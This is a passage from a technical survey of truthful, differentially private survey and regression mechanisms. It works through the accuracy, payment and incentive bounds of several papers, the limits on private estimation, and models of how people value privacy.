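|---|---|---|
| Privacy parameter ε | n^(−1+κ) | 0.00006 |
| Misreporting share α | n^(−κ) | 1.6% |
| Cost threshold τ | n^(1/2−κ) | $16 |
| Squared error of the coefficients | n^(−κ) | 0.016 |
| Total payments | n^(−1/2+κ) | 6 cents |
| Possible gain from lying, η | n^(−3/2+κ) | 0.000006 cents |
| Failure probability φ | n^(−p/2+κ(1+p)) | 25% |

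A larger κ makes the estimate more accurate and tolerates fewer misreporters, but it weakens privacy and raises the total payment.

### Is the stated accuracy correct?

The main theorem gives a squared error of order n^(−κ), but its proof establishes only n^(−κ/2). For a million participants and κ = 0.3, n^(−κ) is about 0.016 and n^(−κ/2) is about 0.13.

The stated rate is right, and a small change to the proof confirms it. Let u be the error due to noise and misreports, and let w be the error ridge regression would make on honest data. The proof expands ‖u + w‖² and bounds the product of the two errors separately, using a loose bound on w that does not shrink as n grows. This leaves terms of order n^(−κ/2). The inequality ‖u + w‖² ≤ 2‖u‖² + 2‖w‖² avoids the product. Both squares on the right are of order n^(−κ), so their sum is too.

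The constants matter more in practice. Take one characteristic and set B = M = 1, so that the true slope lies between −1 and 1. With a million participants and κ = 0.3, γ is about 126,000 and the noise has an average size of

6/(γε) ≈ 0.76.

A true slope of 0.5 could easily come out as −0.2. Ridge regression also shrinks the full-sample slope by about 27 percent, and the slopes used for payments by about 43 percent, because each of those is fitted to only half the data. Guessing a slope of zero might be as accurate. With d characteristics, the noise vector is on average d times as long as with one, although the paper gives the same figure for every d.

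The noise is so large because the settings are designed to make the total payment approach zero. Cummings and colleagues note that an analyst with more money could get a better estimate. For example, with ε = 0.01 and γ = 20,000, the noise would average 0.03 and the full-sample shrinkage would be about 6 percent. Covering the privacy costs of a million people below the $16 threshold would then take up to about $6,300. This figure uses the mechanism's full privacy level of 2ε. The paper's formulas use ε, so they understate privacy costs by a factor of four.

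The 25 percent failure probability is less worrying than it looks, because it is only an upper bound on the chance that more than 1.6 percent of participants, or about 15,800 people, have cost coefficients above $16. The expected number is at most about 4,000. The proof uses Markov's inequality, by which a non-negative quantity exceeds four times its average at most a quarter of the time. If people's costs are independent, the chance of such a large excess among a million people is negligible.

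### Are the rewards large enough?

A more serious problem is that the gain from lying that the theorem allows, η, can exceed the most a liar can lose. Both predictions in the payment formula lie roughly between −B and B, so the worst lie costs a participant only about 4B²b. Cummings and colleagues set b = n^(−3/2), whereas η is of order n^(−3/2+κ), which is larger by a factor of n^κ. For a million participants with B = 1 and κ = 0.3, the worst lie costs 4 billionths of a dollar, while η is about 63 billionths.

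With a tolerance this wide, the theorem hardly restricts what people report. Suppose everyone said that their drinking was exactly average, so that every reported y was zero. The fitted slopes would be pure noise. Anyone below the threshold who switched to a different report would gain at most bB² in payment and save at most τε² in privacy costs, a total almost equal to η. Everyone lying in this way is therefore an approximate equilibrium in nearly the same sense as everyone being honest.

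Nearly all of η comes from the term τε², the privacy cost that a participant might avoid by lying. If her privacy cost is the same whatever she reports, this term disappears. The rest of η is of order n^(−3/2−κ), which is smaller than b, so honesty is then close to optimal. The paper's formal definition of equilibrium uses the same privacy cost for a true and a false report. The term remains a problem for people who feel safer after lying, and they are the people that anyone running a sensitive survey has to worry about.

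The analyst can fix this by paying more. Setting b = n^(−3/2+2κ) leaves τε² unchanged and raises the other part of η to the same order, n^(−3/2+κ). A substantial lie now costs about n^κ times η. The total payment rises to order n^(−1/2+2κ), which still goes to zero if κ is below 1/4.

This repair follows from the paper's formulas, but it needs a very large sample. At κ = 0.2 the total payment falls like n^(−0.1), so halving it takes about 1,000 times as many participants. With B = M = 1, one characteristic and a million participants, the bound on η is about 4.5b, slightly more than the worst lie can cost. Bringing it down to b would take about seven billion participants. The bound is pessimistic because it assumes that each misreporter has the most influence ridge regression allows. When characteristics are well spread out, one false answer moves the estimate by order 1/n instead of 1/γ.

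Larger payments also have no effect where a report doesn't change q. Suppose θ is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and individual variation between −2 and 2. For a participant with x = 1, every answer between −1 and 1 is equally compatible with every possible slope, so all these answers give q = 0 and earn the same payment. The model of Cummings and colleagues allows such distributions, so a strict incentive for honesty needs the further assumption that a higher answer is always evidence of a higher slope. Participants with x = 0 also earn the same whatever they say, but this is harmless because their answers have no weight in the fit.

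### Extreme values and random joint privacy

The 2015 mechanism requires a known limit on everyone's answers and characteristics. Qiu, Liu and Wang drop this requirement in *Truthful Generalized Linear Models* (2022). They also cover logistic regression, which predicts yes-or-no answers, and Poisson regression, which predicts counts such as the number of drinks last week. In these models, the average answer is a curved function of θ · x.

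Their main results allow heavy-tailed answers, where very large values are fairly common. The analyst clips each answer, replacing any value beyond a set limit with that limit. For linear regression, the analyst then runs ordinary least squares on the clipped answers, without the ridge term γ. The rest of the mechanism resembles the 2015 one.

Qiu and colleagues also clip the noisy coefficients to a known range, which prevents negative payments unless someone's characteristics are extreme. But clipped noise no longer averages zero, so it adds to the possible gain from lying, unlike the noise in the 2015 paper.

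Without the ridge term, the sensitivity is limited only for typical datasets. Qiu and colleagues therefore weaken the privacy guarantee to *random* joint differential privacy. A mechanism satisfies this with parameters ε and φ if, with probability at least 1 − φ over the random draw of the data,

Pr[M(D)₋ᵢ ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′)₋ᵢ ∈ S] for every set S,

where D and D′ again differ only in participant i's data.

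The slack δ in ordinary joint privacy lets the bound fail slightly for particular outputs, but every dataset still has some protection. Under random joint privacy, φ allows an unusual dataset to have no protection, while most datasets have the full protection of ε. In the earlier example where everyone had almost the same blood pressure, one answer could have a huge effect on the published slope without violating the definition. The guarantee also assumes that the data come from the model, so it may not hold if a group coordinates its reports to expose someone.

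For linear regression with n participants, ε is set to n^(−r), with r between 1/4 and 1/3. Ignoring logarithms, the squared error is of order n^(−r) and the total payment is of order n^(1−4r). At r = 0.3 and a million participants, ε is 0.016, much larger than in the 2015 mechanism. The total payment still approaches zero as n grows because Qiu and colleagues assume that a participant's privacy cost is at most about cε⁴, so halving ε cuts this limit by a factor of 16. If the cost were of order cε², the total payment would grow with the number of participants.

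Much of the difference comes from a looser analysis. The paper bounds the sensitivity of least squares by the clipping limit times a quantity of order 1/√n. But when the characteristics are well spread out, one person's data moves the estimate by only about 1/n, ignoring the clipping limit and logarithms, so the analyst adds far more noise than necessary. With the sharper bound, ε could shrink almost as fast as 1/n, and it should be enough to assume quadratic privacy costs.

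The rates are much worse when characteristics are heavy-tailed as well. Qiu and colleagues treat this case only for linear regression and assume a privacy cost of about cε⁹. The squared error then falls no faster than n^(−1/36), so halving it would take about 69 billion times as many participants.

### Does the method work for yes-or-no answers?

Logistic regression would be the natural extension of the survey, because it relates a yes-or-no answer to people's characteristics. The standard estimate has no explicit formula, so computers find it by repeatedly improving a guess. Qiu and colleagues replace it with an estimate that does have a formula. They transform each answer by the inverse of the model's curve, then apply least squares to the results.

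An example shows that this does not give the right coefficient. Suppose the participants form two equally large groups, coded x = 1 and x = −1, and that 73 percent of the first group and 27 percent of the second would truthfully say yes. θ is then 0.5 on the paper's scale. The method codes a yes as 1 and a no as −1. The inverse curve is infinite at both values, so the method first moves them slightly towards zero. The transformation then turns every yes into some number L and every no into −L, and least squares returns about 0.46L.

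With a million participants and ε = n^(−0.3), L is about 2.06, so the estimate settles near 0.95 instead of 0.5. With a billion participants, the estimate would be about 1.44. L keeps growing with the sample, so more data makes the estimate worse until it reaches the limit on its size. Even without privacy noise or lying, this contradicts the paper's claim that the error goes to zero. The incentive result for logistic regression relies on the same claim.

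Poisson regression fails for a similar reason. The method replaces each zero count with a small number that shrinks as n grows, then takes the logarithm of every count. The logarithms of these replacements become more and more negative and eventually dominate the fit. Linear regression is unaffected because it needs no transformation.

Qiu and colleagues rule out existing private methods for logistic regression, arguing that they need several rounds of interaction, whereas the analyst collects data only once. But a trusted analyst who holds all the reports can repeat a calculation without contacting anyone again. Cummings and colleagues say that other private fitting methods could replace theirs and "would likely yield even better accuracy guarantees". Someone would still have to prove that payments based on such a fit reward honesty.

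### Many characteristics, few of which matter

A medical study may record thousands of genetic markers for each participant, although only a handful affect the answer. *Truthful High Dimensional Sparse Linear Regression* addresses this situation. It assumes at most k of the d coefficients are nonzero, and aims to let d be much larger than n.

The mechanism adds noise before the analyst fits the coefficients. The analyst first computes two summaries of the clipped data: how each pair of characteristics varies together, and how each characteristic varies with the answer. The analyst then adds normally distributed noise to both and proceeds as follows.

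1. In the first summary, the analyst sets small entries to zero, on the assumption that most characteristics are nearly unrelated.
2. The analyst computes least-squares coefficients from the two summaries.
3. The analyst moves every coefficient towards zero by a fixed amount, and sets it to exactly zero if it would otherwise change sign.

Clipping limits how much one person can change the summaries, whatever the dataset. The mechanism therefore satisfies ordinary joint differential privacy, with parameters 2ε and 3δ, and doesn't need the random version. The payment rule is the same as before.

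The table compares the three results for linear regression, ignoring logarithms. The last row uses κ = 0.3, r = 0.3 and r = 0.4, respectively.

| | Cummings and colleagues | Qiu and colleagues, heavy-tailed answers | *Truthful High Dimensional Sparse Linear Regression* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of joint privacy | Pure | Random | With slack δ |
| ε | n^(−1+κ), κ < 1/2 | n^(−r), 1/4 < r < 1/3 | n^(−r), 1/3 < r < 1/2 |
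| Assumed limit on privacy cost | cε² | About cε⁴ | About cε³ |
| Squared error | n^(−κ) | n^(−r) | n^(−1+2r) |
| Total payments | n^(−1/2+κ) | n^(1−4r) | n^(1−3r) |
| Misreporters tolerated among a million people | 15,800 | 4 | 0 |

The two later papers allow for so few misreporters because they assume that very high privacy costs are exponentially rare, so a threshold that grows only logarithmically in n covers almost everyone. This assumption is much stronger than the one in 2015, and it would fail if a few people misreported as a prank.

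Both papers also have the problem of small rewards, because the possible gain from lying is of the same order as the payments, apart from logarithms. The 2024 paper states a smaller gain, n^(−1−r), but its proof adds this to a privacy term of order n^(−3r), which is larger throughout the permitted range. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that honesty gives each participant the highest average utility. For linear regression, multiplying the payment scale by a small power of n would again help. The total payment would still vanish if the exponent were below 4r − 1 in the 2022 mechanism or 3r − 1 in the 2024 one.

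The cubic privacy cost in the 2024 paper also seems avoidable. The noise in the summaries contributes a term of order 1/(nε) in the proof, but the final bound replaces it with the much larger 1/(ε√n). Keeping the original term would permit a smaller ε. The paper says that ε can shrink faster than 1/√n, as in the 2015 result, but its error bound requires ε to shrink more slowly than that.

A deeper problem is that the central claim, that d can exceed n, relies on two assumptions that conflict as d grows. The paper assumes that the variance of the characteristics in any direction is at most of order 1/d. This keeps the length of each person's list roughly constant, so the noise doesn't have to grow with d. The paper also assumes that κ∞, which measures how far the characteristics vary in every direction, stays constant. But κ∞ can't be larger than the smallest of these variances, so it must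 shrink at least as fast as 1/d.

The accuracy theorem requires n to be at least of order 1/(ε²κ∞), and so at least of order d/ε². With 10,000 genetic markers and ε = 0.1, that means about a million participants, before counting the other factors in the condition. The theorem as stated does not cover studies with more characteristics than people. Keeping the variances constant would remove the conflict, but each person's list would then get longer with every added characteristic, and the analyst would have to add more noise to hide it.

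## What happens to privacy and accuracy as the number of participants grows?

With more participants, the analyst can publish a more accurate estimate, promise stronger privacy or pay less in total. The analyst has to trade these gains off against each other, and the balance depends on how fast ε is lowered as n grows. The trade-off is clearest when estimating a single proportion. Regression adds a further penalty for each characteristic in the model.

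### Three sources of error

Suppose the n participants are a random sample from a large population, and the analyst wants to know the share of that population whose true answer is yes. The published share can be wrong because the sample is unrepresentative, the analyst added noise, or some people lied or did not take part. The table shows the size of each error for ε = 0.1 and a misreporting share α of 2 percent.

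| Source of error | Size | 1,000 participants | 100,000 participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling (standard deviation) | At most 0.5/√n | 1.6 points | 0.16 points |
| Privacy noise (average size) | 1/(εn) | 1 point | 0.01 points |
| Misreporting | At most α | 2 points | 2 points |

Sampling error and noise shrink as the survey grows, but the error from misreporting does not. That error is largest when all the misreporters push the estimate the same way, for example when everyone who lies answers no when the truth is yes. In a large survey it can easily be the biggest error, and the analyst can reduce it only by paying enough to get people with higher privacy costs to answer truthfully.

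Ghosh and colleagues compare the estimate with the true share among the n people surveyed, so their accuracy guarantee has no term for sampling error. This comparison is right if those people are the whole population, such as all the professors at one university. In that case, noise is the only source of error if everyone is honest.

### When the noise stops mattering

The average noise, 1/(εn), is smaller than the largest possible sampling error, 0.5/√n, once n exceeds 4/ε², which is 400 people at ε = 0.1. Comparing standard deviations is slightly fairer. The standard deviation of Laplace noise is √2 times its average size, so the threshold rises to 8/ε², or 800 people.

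Beyond that point privacy soon becomes cheap in terms of accuracy. When the true share is near one half, the variance of an honest survey's estimate is

1/(4n) + 2/(εn)².

To be as accurate as a noiseless survey of m people, a private survey needs at most 8/ε² additional participants, however large m is. At ε = 0.1, a private survey needs about 10,750 people to match a noiseless survey of 10,000. At ε = 0.01, the limit on additional participants rises to 80,000.

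An analyst who wants to keep the error near r needs about 1/(4r²) people to control the sampling error and 1/(εr) to control the noise. *Private Learning in Bilateral Trade* (Di Gregorio, Fusco and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar pattern for a broker who uses past valuations to set a price at which a buyer and a seller will trade. If the valuations are spread smoothly enough, the broker can come within r of the best achievable gain from trade with about 1/r² + 1/(εr) samples, ignoring logarithmic factors.

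All this assumes that a trusted analyst adds noise to the total. If people randomise their own answers instead, the resulting noise shrinks at the same rate as the sampling error, 1/√n, and at ε = 0.1 it stays about 20 times as large.

### Why no private estimate can do much better

A different kind of noise would not help. Geng and Viswanath (2012), in *The Optimal Mechanism in Differential Privacy*, work out the best noise to add to a number under ε-differential privacy. Its density falls in steps. At ε = 10, where privacy is very weak, its average size is about a fifteenth of that of Laplace noise. At ε = 0.1, its average size is 9.996 people, compared with 10 for Laplace noise.

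The following argument applies to every private method, including those more sophisticated than adding noise to a count. Suppose that, with ε = 0.1, some private estimate came within 5 people of the true count at least 75 percent of the time, whatever people reported.

1. If 300 people report yes, the estimate lies between 295 and 305 with probability at least 0.75.
2. Now change ten reports from no to yes. Each change can lower the probability of any set of outputs by at most a factor of e^0.1, so ten changes can lower it by at most a factor of e.
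3. The estimate therefore still lies between 295 and 305 with probability at least 0.75/e, which is about 0.276.
4. But the true count is now 310. The estimate misses it by more than 5 people over 27 percent of the time, which contradicts the assumption that it does so at most 25 percent of the time.

For a general ε, the argument changes about 1/ε reports and shows that a private estimate of a share must sometimes be wrong by at least about 1/(2εn). Laplace noise comes close to this limit. At ε = 0.1, the limit is about 5 people, and the noise shifts the count by at most 14 people 75 percent of the time. Allowing a slack δ changes little, because each changed report adds at most δ to the calculation. With δ = 10^(−6), ten changes add at most 0.00001.

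Ghosh and Roth (2010) use the same argument in *Selling Privacy at Auction* to show that the analyst cannot confine the privacy loss to a few people, even when ε can differ from person to person. In a database of 1,000 people, an estimate can come within 25 of the true count at least two-thirds of the time only if at least 900 people have an ε of 0.01 or more. Basing the estimate on a random sample does not avoid this, because everyone who might have been drawn loses some privacy.

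These limits concern the share of yes answers among the people surveyed. In *On the Statistical Complexity of Estimation and Testing under Privacy Constraints*, Lalanne, Garivier and Gribonval (2022) prove a similar limit for the population share. They compare a population in which half the people would say yes with one in which the share is 1/(εn) higher. Samples of n people from the two populations can be paired so that they differ in only about 1/ε answers on average, so a private estimate can't reliably distinguish the populations.

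The paper states that the squared error must be at least 1/(8ε²n²) for some population. The preceding line of its proof has a further factor of 1/e, so the constant should be 1/(8e), about 0.046, instead of 1/8. This does not affect the main conclusion that the best possible squared error is on the order of the larger of 1/n and 1/(εn)², which a noisy count achieves.

Every one of these limits also applies under joint differential privacy, which protects the published estimate as fully as the standard definition does.

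### Regression with many characteristics

In a regression, the privacy penalty also grows with the number of characteristics, d. Cai, Wang and Zhang (2019), in *The Cost of Privacy*, prove that for some true coefficients, any private linear regression has a squared error of at least order

σ² · (d/n + d²/(ε²n²)),

where σ² is the variance of the individual variation. The result holds for ε up to 1 and δ well below 1/n, and the bound stops growing at a constant because the coefficients have a limited size. The term d/n is the ordinary statistical error. The other term comes from privacy, and it is the larger of the two until n exceeds about d/ε². At ε = 0.1, a study with 20 characteristics needs roughly 2,000 participants to reach that point, ignoring constants.

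Cai and colleagues also give an algorithm that matches this limit up to logarithmic factors. It improves an estimate in small steps, each using a new group of participants, and caps each person's influence on a step before adding noise.

A sharper result removes the logarithms. Bombari, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *High-Dimensional Private Linear Regression with Optimal Rates*, study the case in which d and n grow in proportion, where the logarithmic factors had made earlier accuracy guarantees meaningless. They prove that the best possible squared error is of order

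d/n + d²/(ρ²n²),

where ρ is the privacy parameter in zero-concentrated differential privacy. Any ε-differentially private computation meets their condition with ρ = ε, so their lower limit covers pure privacy too. Earlier algorithms set the cap on each person's influence so high that it rarely took effect, and they needed more noise as a result. Bombari and colleagues set it below the typical influence. This distorts many of the individual updates, but the reduction in noise more than makes up for it.

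The truthful regression mechanism of Cummings and colleagues falls well short of these rates. With a million participants and ε = 0.00006, its squared error is of order 0.016, while the privacy term in the lower limit is of order 0.00025 for a fixed number of characteristics. A better private fit could close much of this gap.

A private fit can be accurate even when a study has more characteristics than people. Cai and colleagues show that if only k of the d coefficients are nonzero, the error depends on about k · ln(ed/k) instead of d, again up to logarithmic factors. With 10,000 genetic markers, five of which matter, that is about 43 instead of 10,000. Their algorithm keeps only the largest coefficients after each step, so the noise in the others does not build up. It assumes that participants report their data honestly.

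### Three ways to set ε

The analyst chooses how strong the privacy becomes as the survey grows. The next table compares three policies: keeping ε at 0.1, setting it to 1/√n, and setting it to 100/n. It assumes that everyone has a cost coefficient of c = $200, takes part and tells the truth. The last two columns give the total payment needed to compensate people for their privacy costs, without any extra reward for honesty.

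| Policy | Participants | ε | Average noise (points) | Sampling error (points) | Total if each cost is cε² | Total if each cost is cε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.6 | $2,000 | $20,000 |
| | 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | $20,000 | $200,000 |
| | 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.05 | $2,000,000 | $20,000,000 |
| ε = 1/√n | 1,000 | 0.032 | 3.2 | 1.6 | $200 | $6,300 |
| | 10,000 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.5 | $200 | $20,000 |
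| | 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.05 | $200 | $200,000 |
| ε = 100/n | 1,000 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.6 | $2,000 | $20,000 |
| | 10,000 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.5 | $200 | $20,000 |
| | 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.05 | $2 | $20,000 |

If ε stays at 0.1, the noise soon becomes negligible as the number of participants, n, grows, but each new participant needs as much compensation as the last. Setting ε to 1/√n keeps the noise at twice the sampling error, whatever the survey's size.

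Setting ε to 100/n keeps the noise at one percentage point as n grows, and each additional participant strengthens everyone's privacy. With a million people, an observer who starts out 50 percent sure of someone's answer can become at most 0.0025 percentage points more or less sure. If each person's privacy cost grows with the square of ε, compensating all of them takes $2 in total. But the estimate is only about as accurate as an ordinary survey of 1,250 people, so the other participants add almost nothing to its accuracy.

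### A vanishing total or sampling-level accuracy

Under quadratic costs, the total compensation is T = ncε². It goes to zero only if ε shrinks faster than 1/√n. Solving for ε and comparing the average noise with the largest sampling error gives

noise / sampling error = 2√(c/T).

The ratio of noise to sampling error does not depend on the number of participants. If c is $200 and the analyst spends $800 in total, the noise equals the sampling error in a survey of any size. If the analyst spends only $2, the noise is 20 times the sampling error. If total spending falls toward zero as the number of participants grows, the ratio grows without limit, although both the noise and the sampling error can still shrink. For example, with ε = n^(−3/4), the noise falls like n^(−1/4) while the sampling error falls like n^(−1/2).

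Ghosh and colleagues can prove that their survey's total cost falls like 1/n because they hold the target error fixed as the survey grows. If the analyst instead tightens the target in line with the sampling error, the 1/n disappears from their formula and the cost stops falling, even if the threshold τ stays the same.

In practice, the threshold τ may also have to rise. In a survey of a million people, only about 500 can misreport if the resulting error is to stay below the sampling error, so the payments must be high enough for all but the most reluctant 0.05 percent. Suppose the chance that someone's cost coefficient exceeds t falls like 1/t², a case that Cummings and colleagues allow. Then τ grows like n^(1/4), and so does the total payment when ε = 1/√n. A survey with a hundred times as many people would cost about three times as much.

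Linear costs are less forgiving. The total is now T = ncε, so the average noise in the published share is

1/(εn) = c/T.

With c = $200, noise of one percentage point costs $20,000 whether the survey has a thousand participants or a million. Spending only $200 would give noise averaging 100 points, which makes the estimate useless, so the total cost cannot approach zero while the estimate stays informative. Making the noise as small as the sampling error costs 2c√n, which is $40,000 for 10,000 people and $400,000 for a million. Recruiting more people at a fixed noise level still improves the estimate, because it reduces the sampling error without increasing the total cost.

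Ghosh and Roth's result shows that this is not a peculiarity of Laplace noise. For an estimate to come within a share r of the truth at least two-thirds of the time, the analyst must compensate at least (1 − 4r)n people for a privacy loss of 1/(4rn) each. If everyone's cost is exactly cε, the total is at least

c(1 − 4r)/(4r),

which doesn't depend on n. For r = 0.01 and c = $200, it is $4,800. If everyone's cost is exactly cε², the minimum is c(1 − 4r)/(16r²n). This falls like 1/n when r is fixed, but it approaches c/4, or $50, when r shrinks with the sampling error. Joint privacy cannot lower either minimum, because its ε also covers the published estimate. People whose true costs are below these formulas would accept less.

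For an analyst planning a real survey, the conflict under quadratic costs hardly matters. With 10,000 people, the $800 that keeps noise down to the sampling error is 8 cents each. Cummings and colleagues note that total costs would no longer go to zero if each participant had a fixed cost. Even at $1 per person, that cost would be $10,000, and eliminating the $800 in privacy compensation would save less than a tenth of the total while making the estimate much worse.

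The conflict also depends on the exponent in the privacy cost. If each person's cost is cε³, the analyst can set ε = n^(−0.4). The total cost then falls like n^(−0.2), and the noise in a published share falls like n^(−0.6), faster than the sampling error. The later work on truthful regression assumes cubic or steeper costs, which would allow a survey to have both a vanishing total cost and noise below the sampling error.

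## What must be true of people's privacy costs and beliefs?

Compensating a million participants costs $2 in total if their privacy costs are quadratic in ε and $20,000 if they are linear, assuming a cost coefficient of $200 and noise of one percentage point. Truthful surveys and regressions therefore depend heavily on how much people mind a small loss of privacy, and also on what participants believe about one another. Their guarantees of truthfulness exclude the people who mind most.

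### Linear costs

Ghosh and Roth assume that a participant loses exactly cε. Differential privacy limits how much her expected future can worsen, but does not imply that it worsens by that much. Kobbi Nissim, Claudio Orlandi and Rann Smorodinsky therefore proposed assuming only that she loses at most cε. Pai and Roth describe this as the most conservative approach and note that the other models in their survey all satisfy it.

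The actual loss can be far smaller than the limit. *Redrawing the Boundaries on Purchasing Data from Privacy-Sensitive Individuals* (Nissim, Vadhan and Xiao, 2014) gives an example similar to this one. An analyst publishes a noisy count of 999 people's yes answers, and releases a scrambled version of Ann's answer only if that count is zero or less. Ann's ε is 0.1 because it has to cover the case where all 999 say no. But if 300 of them say yes, the chance that the analyst releases anything about her is less than one in a trillion.

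Whether cε is a person's exact cost or only an upper limit matters when the analyst asks people for their costs. Suppose the analyst runs an auction, buys data from the cheapest sellers and pays each of them $12. At ε = 0.1, Ann's coefficient of $200 means she could lose up to $20, but she expects to lose only $5. If she states $200, the analyst turns her down. If she states $50, she sells her data and gains $7. Ghosh and Roth's auction is truthful only if the cost is exactly cε. The peer-prediction survey requires only that the cost be at most cε, although it overpays anyone whose real loss is smaller.

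If Ann's privacy cost depended only on ε, it would also be the same whatever she reported, so privacy would never give her a reason to lie.

### Why the cost may be quadratic

Chen, Chong and colleagues (2012), in *Truthful Mechanisms for Agents that Value Privacy*, let the cost depend on the outcome that actually occurs. If an outcome was about equally likely whatever Ann reported, it tells observers little about her and should cost her little. In the version that Ghosh and colleagues use, the cost of an outcome o is at most

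c · |ln(Pr[o if she says yes] / Pr[o if she says no])|,

with everyone else's reports held fixed. The logarithm is the change in an observer's log-odds, and it never exceeds ε in size. The cost can also be negative, since some outcomes improve Ann's reputation.

Suppose 300 of the other 999 people say yes and Ann's true answer, which she would like to hide, is also yes. The analyst publishes the count with ε = 0.1. If the published number is above 301, an observer who knows the other answers becomes more suspicious of her, which costs her $20. If it is below 300, the observer becomes less suspicious, and she gains $20. When she tells the truth, she loses $20 half the time and gains $20 about 45 percent of the time, so her average cost is about 97 cents. When she lies, the probabilities are reversed and she gains about 97 cents on average. Lying therefore saves her about $1.94 on average,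 much less than the $20 she could lose in a single outcome.

The same reasoning works for any ε-private computation. Let P(o) and P′(o) be the probabilities of outcome o when she tells the truth and when she lies, and let v(o) be its cost to her. Since v(o) is at most cε in size, lying saves her at most

Σ v(o) · [P(o) − P′(o)] ≤ cε · Σ |P(o) − P′(o)| ≤ cε · 2(e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1) ≤ cε².

One factor of ε limits how much any outcome reveals, and the other limits how much a lie changes the probability of each outcome. Chen, Chong and colleagues use a looser bound for the second factor, so Ghosh and colleagues arrive at 4cε². With the tighter bound, the survey's quadratic payments could be a quarter as large.

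This argument limits how much Ann can save by lying, but not her privacy cost. Suppose she dislikes any change in what people think of her, in either direction. Almost every outcome then costs her $20, and her average cost is about $19.50 whatever she says. Declining doesn't help, because the analyst counts a refusal as a no. A payment of $2 is enough to keep her honest, but it leaves her about $17.50 worse off than if the survey had never happened. A budget that shrinks to zero can therefore buy honest answers without compensating people for the harm.

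The cubic and steeper costs in the later regression papers need a stronger assumption, such as that an outcome's cost grows with the square, or a higher power, of the change in log-odds. But if Ann wants observers to think a yes is less likely, even a small change in their beliefs normally affects her in proportion to its size, which gives quadratic costs.

David Xiao had earlier proposed measuring privacy cost by the mutual information between a person's type and the outcome, which is how much the outcome reveals about the type on average. Pai and Roth recount an objection that supposes a preference for rye or wheat bread is embarrassing, and that the two preferences are equally common. Under Xiao's measure, someone who orders her favourite sandwich has a high privacy cost, and someone who orders at random has none. Yet observers see the same thing in both cases, a person whose sandwich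 is equally likely to be rye or wheat. Chen, Chong and colleagues avoid this problem by basing the cost on what observers believe about her strategy, rather than on the strategy itself.

### Who would reject the quadratic model?

People who know they are close to a threshold have good reason to reject this assumption. Suppose an employer who knows everyone else's answers will dismiss Ann if he thinks a yes from her is more than 50 percent likely, and he currently puts the chance at 49 percent. Losing the job would cost her $1,000. At ε = 0.1, an honest yes raises his estimate above 50 percent 51 percent of the time, and a false no does so 47 percent of the time. Lying saves her about $49 on average, and this saving is roughly proportional to ε until ε is too small to move his estimate past the threshold. Chen, Chong and colleagues acknowledge the problem but reply that people rarely know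 exactly where such a threshold lies, so a small change in belief means only a small change in the risk of dismissal.

The model also leaves out what other people's data reveal about a person. If an observer knows that everyone in a voting district prefers the same candidate, the district's result shows how each person voted. The model assigns this almost no privacy cost, because no single vote changed the result much. A voter might still resent it, although she could not have prevented it by lying.

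Some people may simply dislike admitting something, even to themselves. A smaller ε doesn't reduce that cost.

The quadratic bound also requires pure privacy. When δ is positive, some outcomes may be possible only if Ann says yes, which makes the logarithm infinite. The bound therefore does not directly apply to mechanisms with a positive δ, such as the sparse regression.

### Do people respond to ε in this way?

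*What Are the Chances?* found that people who were told about ε were less willing to share their data when protection was weaker. This is consistent with every model above, so it doesn't help us choose between them. The finding also concerns willingness to share, which is different from willingness to tell the truth. A more informative experiment would vary ε and record the smallest payment people accept. Halving ε should halve that payment if costs are linear in ε and cut it to a quarter if they are quadratic.

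People may not respond to ε so smoothly. Liao, Chen and Huang (2019), in *Prospect Theoretic Analysis of Privacy-Preserving Mechanism*, apply prospect theory, a model from behavioural economics in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to what they expect, and losses count for more. Their value function is

(r − ε)^β for ε up to r, and −λ(ε − r)^β for larger ε,

where r is the level of privacy loss a person regards as normal, λ is at least 1 and measures loss aversion, and β is between 0 and 1.

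For example, when r = 0.5, λ = 2 and β = 1/2, reducing ε from 0.51 to 0.49 raises this value by 0.3, while reducing it from 0.06 to 0.04 raises it by only 0.015. Someone like this cares much more about whether protection meets her expectations than about further improvements. Linear costs would make the two reductions equally valuable.

Liao and colleagues find, through theory and simulation, that an analyst facing more loss-averse people should offer stronger privacy. In their model, participants receive the benefit of the analysis instead of money.

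Loss aversion also changes the outcome-based calculation. If Ann counts losses double, her average cost from an honest yes rises from 97 cents to about $11, but lying still saves her only $2.90. Keeping her honest therefore remains cheap, but compensating her fully becomes much more expensive.

### When the cost is itself a clue

Ghosh and Roth give the example of a woman who visits an oncologist and then demands a much higher price for her medical privacy. Her new price reveals something about her health even if nobody sees her medical record. This problem leads to their impossibility result, that an analyst who asks people for their privacy costs cannot both compensate everyone and learn anything useful.

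Their proof assumes pure differential privacy and an observer who can see the total of all payments. Because joint differential privacy hides Ann's own payment, the analyst could ask each person for her cost coefficient, pay her that amount times ε, and publish a noisy count. This would compensate everyone and produce an accurate count, but as Nissim, Vadhan and Xiao point out, everyone would gain by overstating her cost.

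Hiding payments provably does not help once the mechanism has to be even slightly truthful. This holds even if the mechanism must be truthful only for people who don't care about privacy at all. The result also covers mechanisms with a slack δ, and observers who see only the published count. The analyst can verify the yes-or-no answers, so people can misstate only their costs.

1. Suppose Ann doesn't care about privacy, and the mechanism pays her $100 when she says so. If honesty is best for her, claiming a coefficient of a billion dollars cannot pay more than $100.
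2. Someone whose coefficient really is a billion dollars therefore also receives at most $100. For this to compensate her, the published count must depend hardly at all on her answer or her stated cost.
3. The count must then have almost the same distribution whether her type is "no, with no privacy cost", "yes, with a cost of a billion" or "yes, with no privacy cost".
4. The same argument works for a trillion dollars or any larger amount, so changing her answer from no to yes can have no effect at all when her cost is zero.
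5. Repeating this for each participant shows that the count has the same distribution whether everyone's answer is no or everyone's answer is yes.

The mechanism fails in this way even if no participant cares about privacy, because it must be designed to handle someone who cares enormously.

### Three ways around the impossibility

Each of the following approaches drops one assumption behind the result, but all of them still require the analyst to verify people's answers.

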